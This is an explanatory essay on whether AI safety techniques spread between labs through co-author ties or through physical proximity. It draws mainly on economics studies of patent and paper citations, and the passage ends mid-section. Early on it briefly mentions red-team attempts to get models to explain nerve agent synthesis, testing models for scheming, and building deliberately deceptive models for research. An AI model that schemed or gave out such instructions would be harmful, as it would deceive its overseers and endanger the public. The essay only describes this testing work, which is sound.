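# Do AI Safety Techniques Spread Between Labs Through Co-authors or Through Proximity?

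## What does it mean for a safety technique to spread between labs?

A safety technique is a repeatable method for making an AI system behave as its developers intend, or for finding out whether it does. Some techniques are used in training, such as rewarding a model for answers that people rate highly. Others test a finished model. For example, a team might try to get it to explain how to make a nerve agent and record which tricks worked. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted such work into categories, including making a model less dangerous even when it is inclined to act against its developer's wishes, and deliberately building simple deceptive models on which researchers can test remedies.

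The most capable general AI models are trained by a handful of companies called frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. When one lab finds a safety technique that works, the other labs' models are no safer until the technique reaches those labs, and it is not obvious how that happens. Economists have studied the same problem for inventions since at least the early 1990s, largely by tracing citations. They find that knowledge tends to stay near its source, partly because people who have worked together tend to live near each other. Safety techniques may likewise spread between people who have written papers together, or simply between people who work in the same place.

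### The terms

A *knowledge flow* occurs when one person or organisation uses something that another found out. If the recipient didn't pay the source for it, the flow is also a *knowledge spillover*. For example, a baker might taste a rival's bread, guess that the dough rested overnight and start doing the same. That is a spillover, but it wouldn't be if the baker had paid the rival for a lesson. In AI safety, a lab that uses a technique from a published paper usually benefits from a spillover, because anyone may read the paper for free. Labs may also learn about testing from Apollo Research, a company that tests models for scheming (the covert pursuit of aims the developer did not intend) and ran evaluations for all the major labs in 2025. Anything a lab learns this way is a knowledge flow, but whether it is a spillover depends on who paid and what the payment covered.

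*Localization* is the tendency of knowledge to stay closer to its source than the location of the field's work alone would predict. Suppose 40% of a country's bakers live in the city where the overnight trick began. If 40% of the bakers who adopt it also live there, the trick has spread evenly. If 70% of them do, its spread is localized. AI safety work is so geographically concentrated that there will be plenty of short-distance borrowing even without localization.

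A *co-authorship tie* is a link between two people who have written a paper together. Anyone can count these ties. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps them among researchers in AI safety and AI ethics, placing two authors closer together the more papers they share. The map excludes everyone with only one paper, nearly four in five authors, which leaves 4,564. The paper counts co-authors instead of citations on the grounds that writing with someone shows full engagement with their research agenda. That seems too strong for a paper with forty authors. The measure also misses links between people who never wrote a paper together, such as former flatmates, colleagues who eat lunch together, or a researcher and an old supervisor.

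A lab has *adopted* a technique if it uses the technique in its own research or products. Knowing about the technique or citing it is not enough.

### Four stages of spread

Imagine that a lab in San Francisco publishes a way to train a small second model that reads every request and blocks the dangerous ones. For another lab, "spread" could mean any of these:

1. Hearing of it. A researcher reads the paper, sits in on a talk, or has dinner with one of the inventors. This takes minutes and usually leaves no record.
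2. Citing it. The researcher publishes something and lists the San Francisco paper among the references.
3. Reproducing it. Engineers at the second lab build the filter themselves and get it to catch roughly what the original caught. Details that the paper left out begin to matter here, such as how many false alarms the inventors put up with and what they tried first that failed.
4. Using it in a released model. The filter now stands between the public and a product, which means that somebody also had to accept what it costs in money and speed.

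Adoption begins somewhere in the third stage, when a lab uses the filter in its own experiments. Rebuilding it only to check a rival's results does not count. Release is the most demanding form of adoption and the one that affects the public.

A lab can also skip stages. It can ship the filter without publishing a paper that could cite earlier work, and it may have good reason not to publish. Delaney and colleagues point out that details of a safety method can help people who want to get around it.

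Citations record only the second stage, and the record is quite noisy. Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1992), in *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, treated patent citations as a "paper trail" left by knowledge that is otherwise invisible, but they acknowledged its flaws. The patent examiner decides which citations a patent must carry, so an inventor may never have seen the cited work. An inventor who had seen it may have gained nothing from it. They add in a footnote that their own bibliography contains works they included for completeness and may have learned little from.

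Jaffe and colleagues argued that empty citations make their test conservative. Such citations should scatter without regard to place and blur any geographic pattern, so a pattern that survives is probably real. This argument fails if empty citations are more local than genuine ones, but they found it hard to see how that could be. Their view is reasonable for patents but looks weaker for research papers, whose authors pick their own references. Researchers who cite a friend or the person at the next desk out of courtesy add empty citations between people who already have ties. A count of citations between safety papers could therefore exaggerate the influence of personal ties.

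Citing a method is also different from getting it to work. LISA's *Testimonials Visiting Researchers*, a page of endorsements for a shared office in London, includes one from Joseph Miller, an engineer at the non-profit FAR AI. Miller was studying a paper for follow-up work, and at the office he could ask Arthur Conmy, who wrote it, questions directly. A citation of Conmy's paper would not show whether the two had talked.

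### Where the labs are

Universities, non-profits and government institutes, like frontier labs, both invent safety techniques and adopt them from others. Sometimes they invent a technique before the frontier labs do. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) gathers safety papers from 35 labs and a number of individual authors. Its sources include Google Research, Meta, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, the non-profit Redwood Research, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

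Much of this activity takes place around San Francisco Bay. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google has its headquarters in Mountain View, a few miles from Stanford. Constellation, a research centre that many organisations share, is across the bay in Berkeley. According to its job advertisement *Program Coordinator (UX)*, over 200 people from dozens of safety groups in non-profits, universities, companies and government use the centre each week.

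London is the other centre. Google DeepMind grew there and employs around 2,000 people in the UK, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*. OpenAI has chosen the city for its biggest research hub outside the US, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026), although it had only about 30 researchers there in February 2026. RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027* reports that OpenAI has about 200 staff of all kinds in the city and that the new office will have room for 544. Anthropic had more than 200 people in London in April 2026, and Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026) reports that around 60 of them were safety researchers. These offices are also close together. Google, OpenAI and Meta are already in the district around King's Cross station,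 according to The National's *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute* (2026), and Anthropic is taking space there for 800 people.

The smaller organisations have their own meeting point in the city, the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), which opened its shared office in September 2023. Apollo Research and several training programmes were among the first occupants.

Several organisations now have offices in both centres. UK AISI, part of the British government, opened a San Francisco office partly to engage more with researchers there, according to its *Announcing our San Francisco office*. Hobbhahn (2026), in *Apollo Update May 2026*, announced that Apollo had opened one too. Google has instead been concentrating its AI leadership in California. In 2023 it merged its California lab, Google Brain, with London's DeepMind, but the researchers stayed on separate continents.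 *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, reports that this slowed decisions and frustrated people on both sides. By August 2026 Google had gathered most of the leaders of its Gemini models in Mountain View, while DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis stayed in London. The episode is more about management than the spread of ideas, but it suggests that distance still caused problems even when researchers shared an employer and a body of code.

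Any test of proximity has to use the city where each person works, which is often not the city of the lab's head office. For example, an Anthropic safety researcher in King's Cross works within walking distance of Google's London staff and an ocean away from most of Anthropic.

The two-city picture is incomplete. TMTPost's *消息称Anthropic扩张美国纽约办公室，员工规模将翻番至1000人* reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had decided to double its New York staff to 1,000, and that New York was already its largest office outside San Francisco. Universities are even more scattered. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, a survey of about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, lists Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford among the biggest producers. American authors appeared on 40% of the articles, European authors on 19% and Chinese authors on 12%. ETO defines the field broadly, including fairness and explainable machine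 learning, so its figures cover a wider community than the one that works on frontier models.

Some labs hardly take part in the exchange of safety techniques. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), one contractor's personal impressions from a project to map the field, describes DeepSeek in China and Elon Musk's xAI as having basically no safety teams. It also says that Safe Superintelligence, a company with an estimated 50 employees, had published almost nothing. Distance and missing co-author ties are weak explanations for a technique's absence from labs like these, because there may be nobody there whose job is to pick it up.

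### Three claims in one

The idea that safety techniques spread through co-authors rather than proximity combines three claims, each of which could be true or false regardless of the others.

The first claim is that co-authorship makes a technique more likely to spread. Suppose two researchers in the same city work on the same kind of problem, and one of them has written a paper with the inventor of a technique. If the claim is right, that researcher's lab should be more likely than the other's to adopt the technique, or should adopt it sooner. The two must work on the same kind of problem because people who write together usually share interests, so the co-author might have found the technique anyway.

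The second claim is that place adds little once ties are counted. To test it, compare two co-authors of the inventor, one in the same city and one eight time zones away. If their labs are equally likely to adopt the technique, place has no separate effect. This could hold even if the first claim fails. For example, if everyone reads the same papers online at the same time, neither co-authors nor neighbours have an advantage. Saying that techniques spread through co-authors "rather than" proximity depends on this second claim, and may overstate the contrast. *Proximity*, from the economics newsletter What's New Under the Sun, stresses that most professional ties begin between people who were once in the same place.

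The third is that safety techniques behave like the patents and papers economists have already studied, which is probably not safe to assume. Jaffe and colleagues noted that ideas and algorithms could not be patented when they wrote, so the founding evidence comes from devices, drugs and chemicals and leaves out almost everything that resembles a safety technique. The incentives also differ. A chemical company rarely wants its rivals to copy a process, whereas a lab may want competitors to adopt a safety method because an accident at any one of them could lead to regulation of them all. The same lab may still want to hide the details from attackers, and it is hard to predict which incentive will be stronger.

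### Why the answer matters

Funders already put money into both mechanisms. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — Coworking Space* (2023) records a $3 million grant for the Berkeley office, which people from roughly 20 organisations used at the time. *London Initiative for Safe AI London Coworking Space*, from the same funder (since renamed Coefficient Giving), records £640,000 over two years for coworking space in London. Constellation offers access to people whose work "benefits from proximity to our network".

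The Alignment Project, which UK AISI leads, funds researchers wherever they are. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports a total of £27 million, with Anthropic and OpenAI among the backers, and more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. One of the 60 grants went to a team led by Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT, economists who work in different cities and have written together for many years. A funder who wanted to create new ties would instead have to look for projects that pair people from labs that have never worked together.

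If techniques spread through ties between researchers and not through place, paying for such pairings should spread more techniques per pound than paying rent. If place matters in itself, the rent is worth paying year after year. It is also possible that offices work mainly by creating ties. LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations* describes several visiting trainees who started projects with people at the office whom they had not worked closely with before. LISA collected these endorsements to promote itself, so they show that this happens but are little guide to how often. If introductions are most of what an office provides, a month's visit might achieve nearly as much as a permanent desk, and many more people could have one.

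## How do citations show that knowledge stays near its source?

Much of the evidence that place matters comes from patents, and the industries that produce them tend to cluster. If many of the citations to Stanford's patents come from Silicon Valley, that may be because Stanford patents a lot of semiconductor inventions in a region full of semiconductor engineers. The economist Alfred Marshall argued that an industry gathers in one city because workers with the right skills live there, specialised suppliers set up there, and firms learn from one another. Only the last of these is a spillover, and to isolate it, Jaffe and colleagues compared each citing patent with a similar patent that had no connection to the cited work.

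### The matched-control test

The test has five steps.

1. Choose the originating patents, whose spread the test will follow. Jaffe and colleagues took the 316 successful patent applications that universities made in 1975 and the 482 they made in 1980. For comparison they added company patents of the same years and types, some from the 200 American firms with the largest research budgets and some from other American firms.
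2. Find the citing patents. By the end of 1989 there were about 10,000 of them.
3. Remove self-citations, where the same organisation owns both patents. Nothing has spilled over when a company builds on its own work, and its researchers often share a building. About a quarter of the citations to the big firms' 1980 patents were of this kind.
4. Find a matched control for each citing patent. This is another patent in the same technology class, from the same year, that the patent office granted at nearly the same time. The office had about 400 of these classes, one of which was "Robots".
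5. Compare places. Jaffe and colleagues assigned each patent to the place where the largest number of its inventors lived. They counted how often the citing patents came from the same country, state or metropolitan area as the patent they cited, and then did the same for the controls.

If distance made no difference, the two rates would be about equal. Any excess in the citing rate is the estimate of localization. To check whether chance could explain the excess, Jaffe and colleagues divided it by its standard error:

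$$t = \frac{p_c - p_0}{\sqrt{[p_c(1-p_c) + p_0(1-p_0)]/n}}$$

Here *p<sub>c</sub>* is the share of citing patents that come from the same place as the original, *p<sub>0</sub>* is that share among the controls, and *n* is the number of citations. Chance alone would rarely produce a *t* above about 2.

The method probably underestimates the effect of place. Some companies may have moved to Silicon Valley to pick up their neighbours' ideas. Their patents raise the control rate, so the test subtracts part of the effect it is meant to measure.

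### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are imaginary. A San Francisco lab publishes a filter that blocks dangerous requests, and 250 later papers cite it. Bay Area researchers wrote 150 of them, or 60%. That share overstates the evidence that the technique stayed nearby, because the lab itself wrote 50 of the 150. Without those, 100 of the remaining 200 papers are local, or 50%.

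We can then match each of the 200 citing papers with a control, which is another paper on filters from the same month that does not cite the lab. If Bay Area researchers wrote 90 of these controls, or 45%, the excess falls to five percentage points. *t* is then about 1, so the excess could easily be due to chance.

Meanwhile, a lab in Toronto publishes a rival filter. Excluding self-citations, 200 papers cite it, and 20 of them come from Toronto. That 10% share is a fifth of San Francisco's raw share. But only four of the 200 controls (2%) come from Toronto, so papers that cite the filter are five times as likely to be local as similar papers that don't, and *t* is about 3.4. Toronto's technique is therefore the localized one.

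### The published rates

The real results looked more like Toronto's. The table gives the rates that Jaffe and colleagues reported in 1992 for patents from universities and from firms outside the top 200. Each cell gives the percentage of citing patents that came from the same place as the original, excluding self-citations, followed by the percentage of control patents that did.

| Originating patents | Same country | Same state | Same metropolitan area |
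|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, 1975 | 66.5 / 62.8 | 6.0 / 2.9 | 4.3 / 1.0 |
| Universities, 1980 | 69.3 / 58.5 | 10.5 / 4.1 | 6.9 / 1.1 |
| Other firms, 1975 | 69.5 / 66.3 | 10.7 / 6.4 | 8.7 / 1.2 |
| Other firms, 1980 | 70.4 / 59.6 | 11.3 / 5.2 | 7.0 / 2.3 |

The effect was proportionally largest at the metropolitan level. Patents that cited a 1980 university patent were about six times as likely as their controls to come from the same metropolitan area as the university patent. Even so, 93% of the citing patents came from elsewhere. The big firms' 1975 patents were an exception. Their citations showed no sign of localization by country or state, although 4.5% came from the same metropolitan area, compared with 1.3% of the controls.

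Localization also faded with time. For the 1975 university patents, Jaffe and colleagues estimated that the share of citations from the same state fell from 9.7% in the first year or so to 5.3% after ten years, while the share from the same metropolitan area fell from 4.8% to 3.7%. They had expected a faster decline and suspected that citations added by patent examiners were obscuring it. Applications were secret until the office granted them, so inventors could hardly have known about pending patents, and examiners must have added most of the very early citations.

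These time scales are long by the standards of AI. Even for the 1980 patents, with less than a decade of follow-up, the average citation came more than four years after the original. If proximity mainly gives people a head start, it could strongly affect which lab adopts a safety technique first but have very little effect on which labs eventually adopt it.

### How similar must a control be?

The test works only if the controls are about the same things as the citing patents. In 2005 the economists Peter Thompson and Melanie Fox-Kean argued that the original classes were too broad for this. A class such as "Robots" might contain both welding arms and surgical robots. If the inventors of welding arms are concentrated in Detroit, they will often cite each other, while many of their controls will be surgical robots from other cities. The test will then show localization even if distance has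 no effect. In the invented example, if the controls came from the whole of AI instead of from work on filters, perhaps only 20% would be local, and San Francisco's excess would rise from five points to thirty.

Thompson and Fox-Kean therefore used the patent office's roughly 100,000 subclasses, which were much narrower. They chose controls from the same subclass as the citing patent, and in their strictest version the control also had to share a subclass with the originating patent. According to AcaWiki's *Patent citations and the geography of knowledge spillovers*, a summary of their article, no localization remained at the state or metropolitan level, but the country effect did remain. A purely national effect would do little to help someone choose between an office in San Francisco and one in Boston.

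The original team, Henderson, Jaffe and Trajtenberg, replied in *Patent Citations and the Geography of Knowledge Spillovers* (2005). They praised the care taken with the new data but doubted the conclusion. One objection was that nobody had shown systematically that subclasses give closer technological matches. Another was that the strictest comparison had only 2,122 controls, and a small sample can miss a real effect.

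Matching by narrow subclass leaves many patents without a control. In *Localized knowledge spillovers and patent citations*, Murata, Nakajima and colleagues (2013) found broad-class controls for 60% of citing patents but subclass controls for only 19%. A patent is more likely to have a close match if many people are patenting the same kind of thing at the same time, so the matched patents may be unusual. Subclasses also don't fully solve the original problem. Blit and Packalen (2019) point out that patents tend to cite the patents most similar to them. If architecture patents from San Francisco resemble one another more than they resemble other architecture patents, they will cite one another disproportionately even if knowledge travels freely.

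Murata and colleagues also objected to using state and city boundaries. If a test checks only whether two patents come from the same state, Boston counts as no closer to New Haven than to Los Angeles. The researchers instead measured distances between towns, using 115,905 patents from 1975 to 1979 and almost 650,000 citing patents. For each citation, they drew a random substitute from a pool made up of the citing patent and its controls. These draws showed the distances to expect if inventors cited similar patents without regard to place. They classified a technology as localized if its real citations were more concentrated at short distances than the random ones.

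Citations were localized in over 70% of 384 technology classes with broad controls, and in about a third of 360 classes with narrow controls. Most of the localized classes showed the effect within 200 kilometres. In more than a tenth of classes with narrow controls, citations were more spread out than chance would predict, which helps explain why Thompson and Fox-Kean found nothing when they pooled all technologies. When Murata and colleagues matched by state and metropolitan area instead of distance, they missed over 60% of the classes that their distance measure had identified as localized with narrow controls.

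They then asked how badly matched the controls would have to be to explain away the result. Most classes stayed localized unless the hidden mismatch was extremely large. The best answer to the 2005 dispute is probably that localization is real, but the broad classes exaggerated it and many technologies don't show it. Applying an average to AI safety is therefore risky, because the field could resemble either the third of technologies that are localized or the rest.

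### Change over time

*Knowledge spillovers and patent citations* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2019) found that distance became more important in US patent citations, although the internet should have made it less important. The study took patents that companies and institutions received in 1976, 1986, 1996 and 2006, with at least one American inventor, and followed the citations to each year's group for about ten years. Each group had between 38,000 and 81,000 patents. The table shows the percentage of patents from the same metropolitan area as the original patent, under the broad controls of the first study and the strictest controls of Thompson and Fox-Kean.

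| Year of original | Citing patents | Broad controls | Strictest controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 8.1 | 3.5 | 7.3 |
| 1986 | 8.7 | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| 1996 | 11.9 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| 2006 | 14.1 | 5.4 | 9.4 |

For the 1976 patents, the strictest controls left an excess of less than one percentage point. Kwon and colleagues had over 34,000 of these controls, so sample size was probably not the main reason Thompson and Fox-Kean found so little. But from 1986 onwards the excess was clear even under the strictest controls, and for the 2006 patents it reached almost five points, which means the location of similar patents could not explain about a third of the local citations.

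California accounts for much of the growth. Of the patents that cited a 2006 Californian patent, 36.5% were also from California, compared with 23.1% of the strictest controls. In the rest of the country, the same-state rates were 9.7% and 7.3%. The gap is therefore much wider in California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and much of Google, than in the other states combined. However, patents in computing and communications were not unusually localized. For 2006 patents in that category, 12.8% of citing patents came from the same metropolitan area as the patent they cited, compared with 8.0% of controls.

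Kwon and colleagues don't know why localization grew. They suggest that a few large firms may be producing more of the patents, or that companies increasingly use patents to keep out competitors, but they tested neither idea. They also acknowledge research that points the other way. For example, Kim, Morse and Zingales studied economics and finance articles from 1970 to 2001 and found that the local benefits of working at a top American university had shrunk. AI researchers share their work in papers much as economists do, so this finding may be a better guide to AI research than the patent results. The patent data also end in May 2015, before OpenAI existed.

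### Scientific papers

One might expect distance to matter less for papers, since anyone can read them. Abramo, D'Angelo and Di Costa (2020), in *The role of geographic proximity in knowledge diffusion*, checked this with 161,680 Italian papers from 2010 to 2012 and the 1.8 million papers that had cited them by the end of 2017. They used a gravity model, a formula that economists often apply to trade between countries:

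$$C_{ij} = k\,\frac{M_i^{\alpha} M_j^{\beta}}{d_{ij}^{\gamma}}$$

*C<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of times that papers from town *j* cite papers from town *i*. The two *M*s measure how much research each town publishes, *d<sub>ij</sub>* is the distance between them, and *k* is a constant. The exponent *γ* measures how steeply citations fall with distance. Within Italy it was 0.474, which means that doubling the distance between two towns cut the citations between them by about 28%. It was 0.423 for citations from the rest of Europe and close to zero for those from outside Europe.

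Most of the fall in citations within Italy came over short distances. Abramo and colleagues found that, after adjusting for how much each town published, towns 50 to 400 kilometres apart exchanged about a fifth as many citations as towns within 50 kilometres of each other, and towns more than 800 kilometres apart exchanged about a seventh as many. They also cite work by Belenzon and Schankerman on American universities, in which citations from patents dropped steeply over the first 150 miles and then levelled off. Both patterns suggest that it matters whether people can easily meet, and that an extra few hundred kilometres makes little difference once they can't.

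In *Does the geographic proximity effect on knowledge spillovers vary across research fields?* (2020), the same team, Abramo, D'Angelo and Di Costa, split the data into 244 fields. They report that within Italy, distance reduced citations in all 215 fields that gave a statistically significant result. The effect was strongest in the natural sciences (*γ* of 0.505) and in engineering and technology (0.497), and weakest in the humanities (0.277). AI safety presumably belongs with the sciences. The pattern did not hold between continents, where only 59 fields gave a significant result and citations increased with distance in 26 of them.

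This is weaker evidence than the best patent studies provide. The gravity model adjusts for how much each town publishes, and in the second paper for how much it publishes in relevant fields, but no citing paper has a matched control. The data also include self-citations, and people who cite their own work are usually still in the same town. Abramo and colleagues mention early results from a follow-up in which removing self-citations made proximity less important, especially within Italy. They also describe a study of the life sciences and medicine in which Wuestman, Hoekman and Frenken compared the reference lists of citing and cited papers, since papers that share many references are probably about the same topic. Distance had only a weak effect once the study accounted for this similarity. Thompson and Fox-Kean's objection therefore seems to apply to papers as well, perhaps with more force.

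### Do citations measure knowledge at all?

Better controls can't correct for citations that don't reflect learning. For patents, the main worry is citations added by examiners. *Inventors and the Geographical Breadth of Knowledge Spillovers* (Giuri and Mariani, 2007) cites an estimate that examiners add 41% of the citations in US patents and 93% of those in European ones. Some of the remaining citations also come from people other than the inventor.

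Thompson used the citations added by patent examiners as controls. When a patent has some citations from its inventor and others from its examiner, the two sets can be compared without searching for a similar patent, and the examiner has no obvious reason to favour the inventor's neighbours. If the inventor cites work from closer by than the examiner does, local knowledge is a plausible explanation. Giuri and Mariani describe his evidence for an effect of location as modest.

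Arora, Belenzon and Lee (2017) raise a more serious challenge in *Reversed Citations and the Localization of Knowledge Spillovers*. Jaffe and colleagues had assumed that citations involving no transfer of knowledge scatter at random. Arora and colleagues tested this on citations that were unlikely to involve any transfer from the cited invention to the citing one. Their evidence led them to doubt that local learning explains why citations are local. They accept that knowledge may well spread locally, but think patent citations are unlikely to capture it. If they are right, even a perfectly matched control would leave the main question open, because citing and cited inventors could be neighbours for reasons unrelated to learning.

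Giuri and Mariani instead used a survey of inventors, covering 6,750 European patents. Inventors were asked whether discussions and meetings with people outside their organisation, excluding co-inventors, had contributed to the research, and whether those people were less than an hour's travel away or further. The inventors had used no such contacts for 54.6% of patents, both near and distant contacts for 25.7%, only distant ones for 14.9%, and only near ones for 4.8%.

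These figures are weaker evidence against localization than they look, because they are raw shares, with the same flaw as San Francisco's 60% in the invented example. Far more potential contacts live over an hour away than within an hour, and the survey has no control group to correct for this. Giuri and Mariani also didn't check each patent's citations against its inventor's answers, so the survey can't show which citations were empty. It is more informative about who relies on whom. Highly educated inventors were more likely to draw on distant contacts, while location mattered only in the few regions that did most of the research in the inventor's field. Both findings could apply to AI safety. Many of its researchers have advanced degrees, which would favor distant contacts, but much of the work takes place in two cities, which would make location matter.

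Citations in papers have different problems from citations in patents. Patent applicants must disclose the earlier work they know about, and an examiner checks the list, because the citations help define what the patent's owner can legally claim. Researchers have no comparable duty to list everything that influenced a paper. They may stop citing a method once everyone knows it, and secretive AI labs may not publish at all.

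A paper's references are a more direct record of what its authors know than a list an examiner has completed. But authors can also cite someone for social reasons. Abramo and colleagues suggest that links between mentors and students, or membership of the same school of thought, may produce some of the apparent effect of distance. It would be hard to justify excluding these citations as mere courtesy, though, because a former student who cites an old supervisor partly out of loyalty has probably learned a good deal from that supervisor too.

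## How much of the effect of distance comes from personal ties?

Many researchers take a job near the university where they trained. If one of them cites a former supervisor in the same city, the matched-control test counts the citation as local, although the researcher would probably have cited the same paper even if they lived on another continent. Three groups of researchers have tried to correct for this by identifying which inventors or authors were already connected and measuring how much of the effect of distance remained. Their answers range from most of it to none.

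### Inventors who have shared a patent

Singh (2005), in *Collaborative Networks as Determinants of Knowledge Diffusion Patterns*, used US patents to build a network of more than a million inventors. Two inventors had a direct tie if they had shared a patent. Singh also counted indirect ties. If Rosa shared a patent with Tom, and Tom shared a different one with Mei, but Rosa and Mei never shared one, then the path length between Rosa and Mei is two.

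Singh then estimated how likely one patent was to cite another, depending on whether their inventors lived in the same region, whether they worked for the same firm, and how long the path between them was. Very few pairs of patents are linked by a citation, so a random sample of pairs would be nearly useless. Singh instead collected pairs with a citation, added five pairs without one for each, and weighted the results to reflect how rare citations are.

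Before Singh took account of personal ties, a citation was 66% more likely if the inventors lived in the same region. A direct tie made a citation about four times as likely, and the effect weakened as the chain of ties between the inventors grew longer. Yet including ties reduced the regional effect by only 17%, which would turn the 66% into about 55%.

The two results are compatible because a tie can matter a great deal to the few pairs of inventors who have one and still explain little of the overall effect of distance. Most pairs of inventors in the same region have never shared a patent.

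Singh called the 17% a lower bound, because patents record only a small part of people's professional lives. They don't show who shared a laboratory, attended the same lectures or played football together. Citations that result from these unrecorded ties are counted as part of the effect of region. If region had no effect of its own and patents recorded one in six of the ties that mattered, accounting for the recorded ties would remove about a sixth of the regional effect, which is roughly what Singh found. Ties could therefore explain the whole regional effect, but the 17% doesn't show that they do.

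Singh calls this estimate a lower bound because missing ties make personal ties look less influential than they are. But co-inventors also tend to share interests, which makes their ties look more influential, so the estimate is a lower bound only if the missing ties bias it more than the shared interests do.

Later work suggests that personal ties matter a lot. In *No Inventor Is an Island*, Diemer and Regan (2021) measured informal ties by the number of Facebook friendships between American regions. Like Thompson, they used citations from patent examiners as controls. They report that informal ties and professional networks together explained the whole effect of proximity. However, their Facebook data describe regions, not individual inventors. Two regions with many friendships between them may also share employers, industries or a history of migration, any of which could help ideas spread.

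Singh also found that living in the same region added little to the chance of a citation between inventors who already had close ties. Proximity seems to matter mainly for people who have no other connection. If safety techniques spread the way patented ideas do, opening an office near a rival should help a lab most when its staff know few people there, and much less when many people at the two labs have already worked together.

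*Influence of cognitive, geographical, and collaborative proximity on knowledge production* (2021) found that, among Canadian nanotechnology researchers, the shortest co-authorship path between two people was one of the best predictors of whether one would cite the other. Researchers in the same city were also very likely to cite each other.

### Inventors who worked for several firms

Jaffe and colleagues excluded citations between patents with the same owner. But an inventor who changes employers can cite their own earlier patent, and the test counts this as knowledge passing from one firm to another. Breschi and Lissoni (2005), in *"Cross-Firm" Inventors and Social Networks*, checked how often this happened in Italy.

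They started with a database of 21,526 Italian inventors and nearly 27,000 applications to the European Patent Office. They selected the 366 applications from 1987 to 1989 that other Italian organisations had cited by the end of 1996. These had 483 citations, and they matched each citing patent with a control.

In 76 of the 483 cases, at least one inventor had worked on both the citing and the cited patent, compared with only 17 controls. These repeat inventors rarely moved to another city. About 15% of the inventors in the database had patented for more than one organisation, and of those who had worked for exactly two, 91% had never changed city. Some had changed jobs, while others were probably independent inventors or academics who sold their work to several companies. Of the 121 citing patents from the same city as the patent they cited, 70 shared an inventor with it.

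Breschi and Lissoni ran the test three times. The first run used all the patents. The second left out every case in which the citing patent or its control shared an inventor with the original. The third also left out cases in which a chain of co-inventors of any length connected either patent to the original. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of citing patents from the same place as the original, then the same percentage for the controls.

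| Area | All patents | Without shared inventors | Also without chains of co-inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 25.1 / 17.4 | 12.5 / 12.5 | 8.5 / 10.9 |
| Province | 38.7 / 29.8 | 27.8 / 25.8 | 21.8 / 22.7 |
| Region | 53.8 / 40.6 | 46.1 / 37.8 | 40.2 / 33.8 |

With all patents included, the Italian results resembled the American ones. Excluding shared inventors eliminated the excess for cities and left an excess for provinces that was small enough to be due to chance. But the regional excess fell only from 13.2 percentage points to 8.3 without shared inventors, and to 6.4 without chains of co-inventors. About half of the regional effect therefore remained after every correction, although by then it was only just statistically significant.

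The network still mattered. Among the pairs connected only by a chain, 41% of the citing patents were a single step from the original, compared with 20% of the controls. In a companion study, Breschi and Lissoni found that a connection of more than four steps made no noticeable difference to the chance of a citation. Four steps is a long way for technical advice to travel by word of mouth, and some of the longer chains probably just indicate that people work in the same industry.

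Removing people who had cited themselves, though, made localization disappear in Italian cities. These people had not learned anything from a co-inventor. Breschi and Lissoni doubt that all such citations represent spillovers, since an inventor may take private know-how from one employer to the next and be paid for it each time. They add that the inventor joined a different team at each firm, so new colleagues may have learned something. Similarly, an engineer who leaves one AI lab and rebuilds its safety filter at another would spread the technique without any need for a co-authorship tie between the labs.

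The Italian result is also uncertain because removing shared inventors left only 399 citing patents, few enough that the test could have missed a moderate city effect. The 95% confidence interval includes odds of being local up to 56% higher for citing patents than for controls. Nearly a third of the original patents came from the province of Milan, so the result also depends heavily on how that one area works.

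A more basic problem is that inventors may not have chosen most of these citations. If examiners add as many of the citations in European patents as Giuri and Mariani suggest, most of the citations between an inventor's old and new patents came from an examiner who noticed that the two inventions were alike. Those citations would be evidence that people keep working on the same things after they change jobs, which is plausible but is not quite a flow of knowledge.

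In *Mobility of skilled workers and co-invention networks* (2009), Breschi and Lissoni extended the work to American inventors in drugs, biotechnology and organic chemistry, again using applications to the European Patent Office. They report that the effect of proximity was "greatly reduced" after they accounted for inventors who changed employers and the network that resulted. Their explanation, as in Italy, was that researchers who change employers seldom move far, so their contacts stay nearby.

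An earlier version of the American study, *Mobility of inventors and the geography of knowledge spillovers* (Breschi and Lissoni, 2006), argues that technological distance is partly a measure of social distance. Inventors who patent in the same narrow subclass are more likely to have worked together than inventors who share only a broad class. By insisting on controls from the same subclass, Thompson and Fox-Kean may therefore have removed some of the influence of personal ties along with that of subject matter. A very strict control can hide a real flow of knowledge if the only people who work on a topic all know each other, as is the case for several topics in AI safety.

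Lissoni and colleagues (2010), in *The geography of knowledge spillovers*, went further and concluded that spatial distance is "just a proxy for social distance". They found that an inventor's contacts carried knowledge back to places where the inventor used to live as well as to the current one, which is hard to explain by proximity alone. But "just a proxy" overstates the Italian evidence, in which half the regional effect remained, and is stronger than the wording of the 2009 article.

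### Mathematicians and their advisers

Records of who knows whom are much richer in mathematics. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists where and when mathematicians earned their doctorates and who supervised them. Head, Li and Minondo (2019), in *Geography, Ties, and Knowledge Flows*, combined it with data on papers and workplaces to identify 14 kinds of tie, including co-authors, former colleagues, people who overlapped on the same doctoral programme, and "academic siblings", who had the same adviser. Mathematicians are also relatively strict about citations. They must cite the theorems they use in a proof, and the average mathematics paper cites only 18 works, compared with 30 in economics.

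The study starts from a simple model. Authors can cite a paper only if they know about it, and they should cite it only if it is relevant. Head and colleagues therefore assume that a citation occurs when

$$\text{awareness} \times \text{relevance} > \text{threshold}$$

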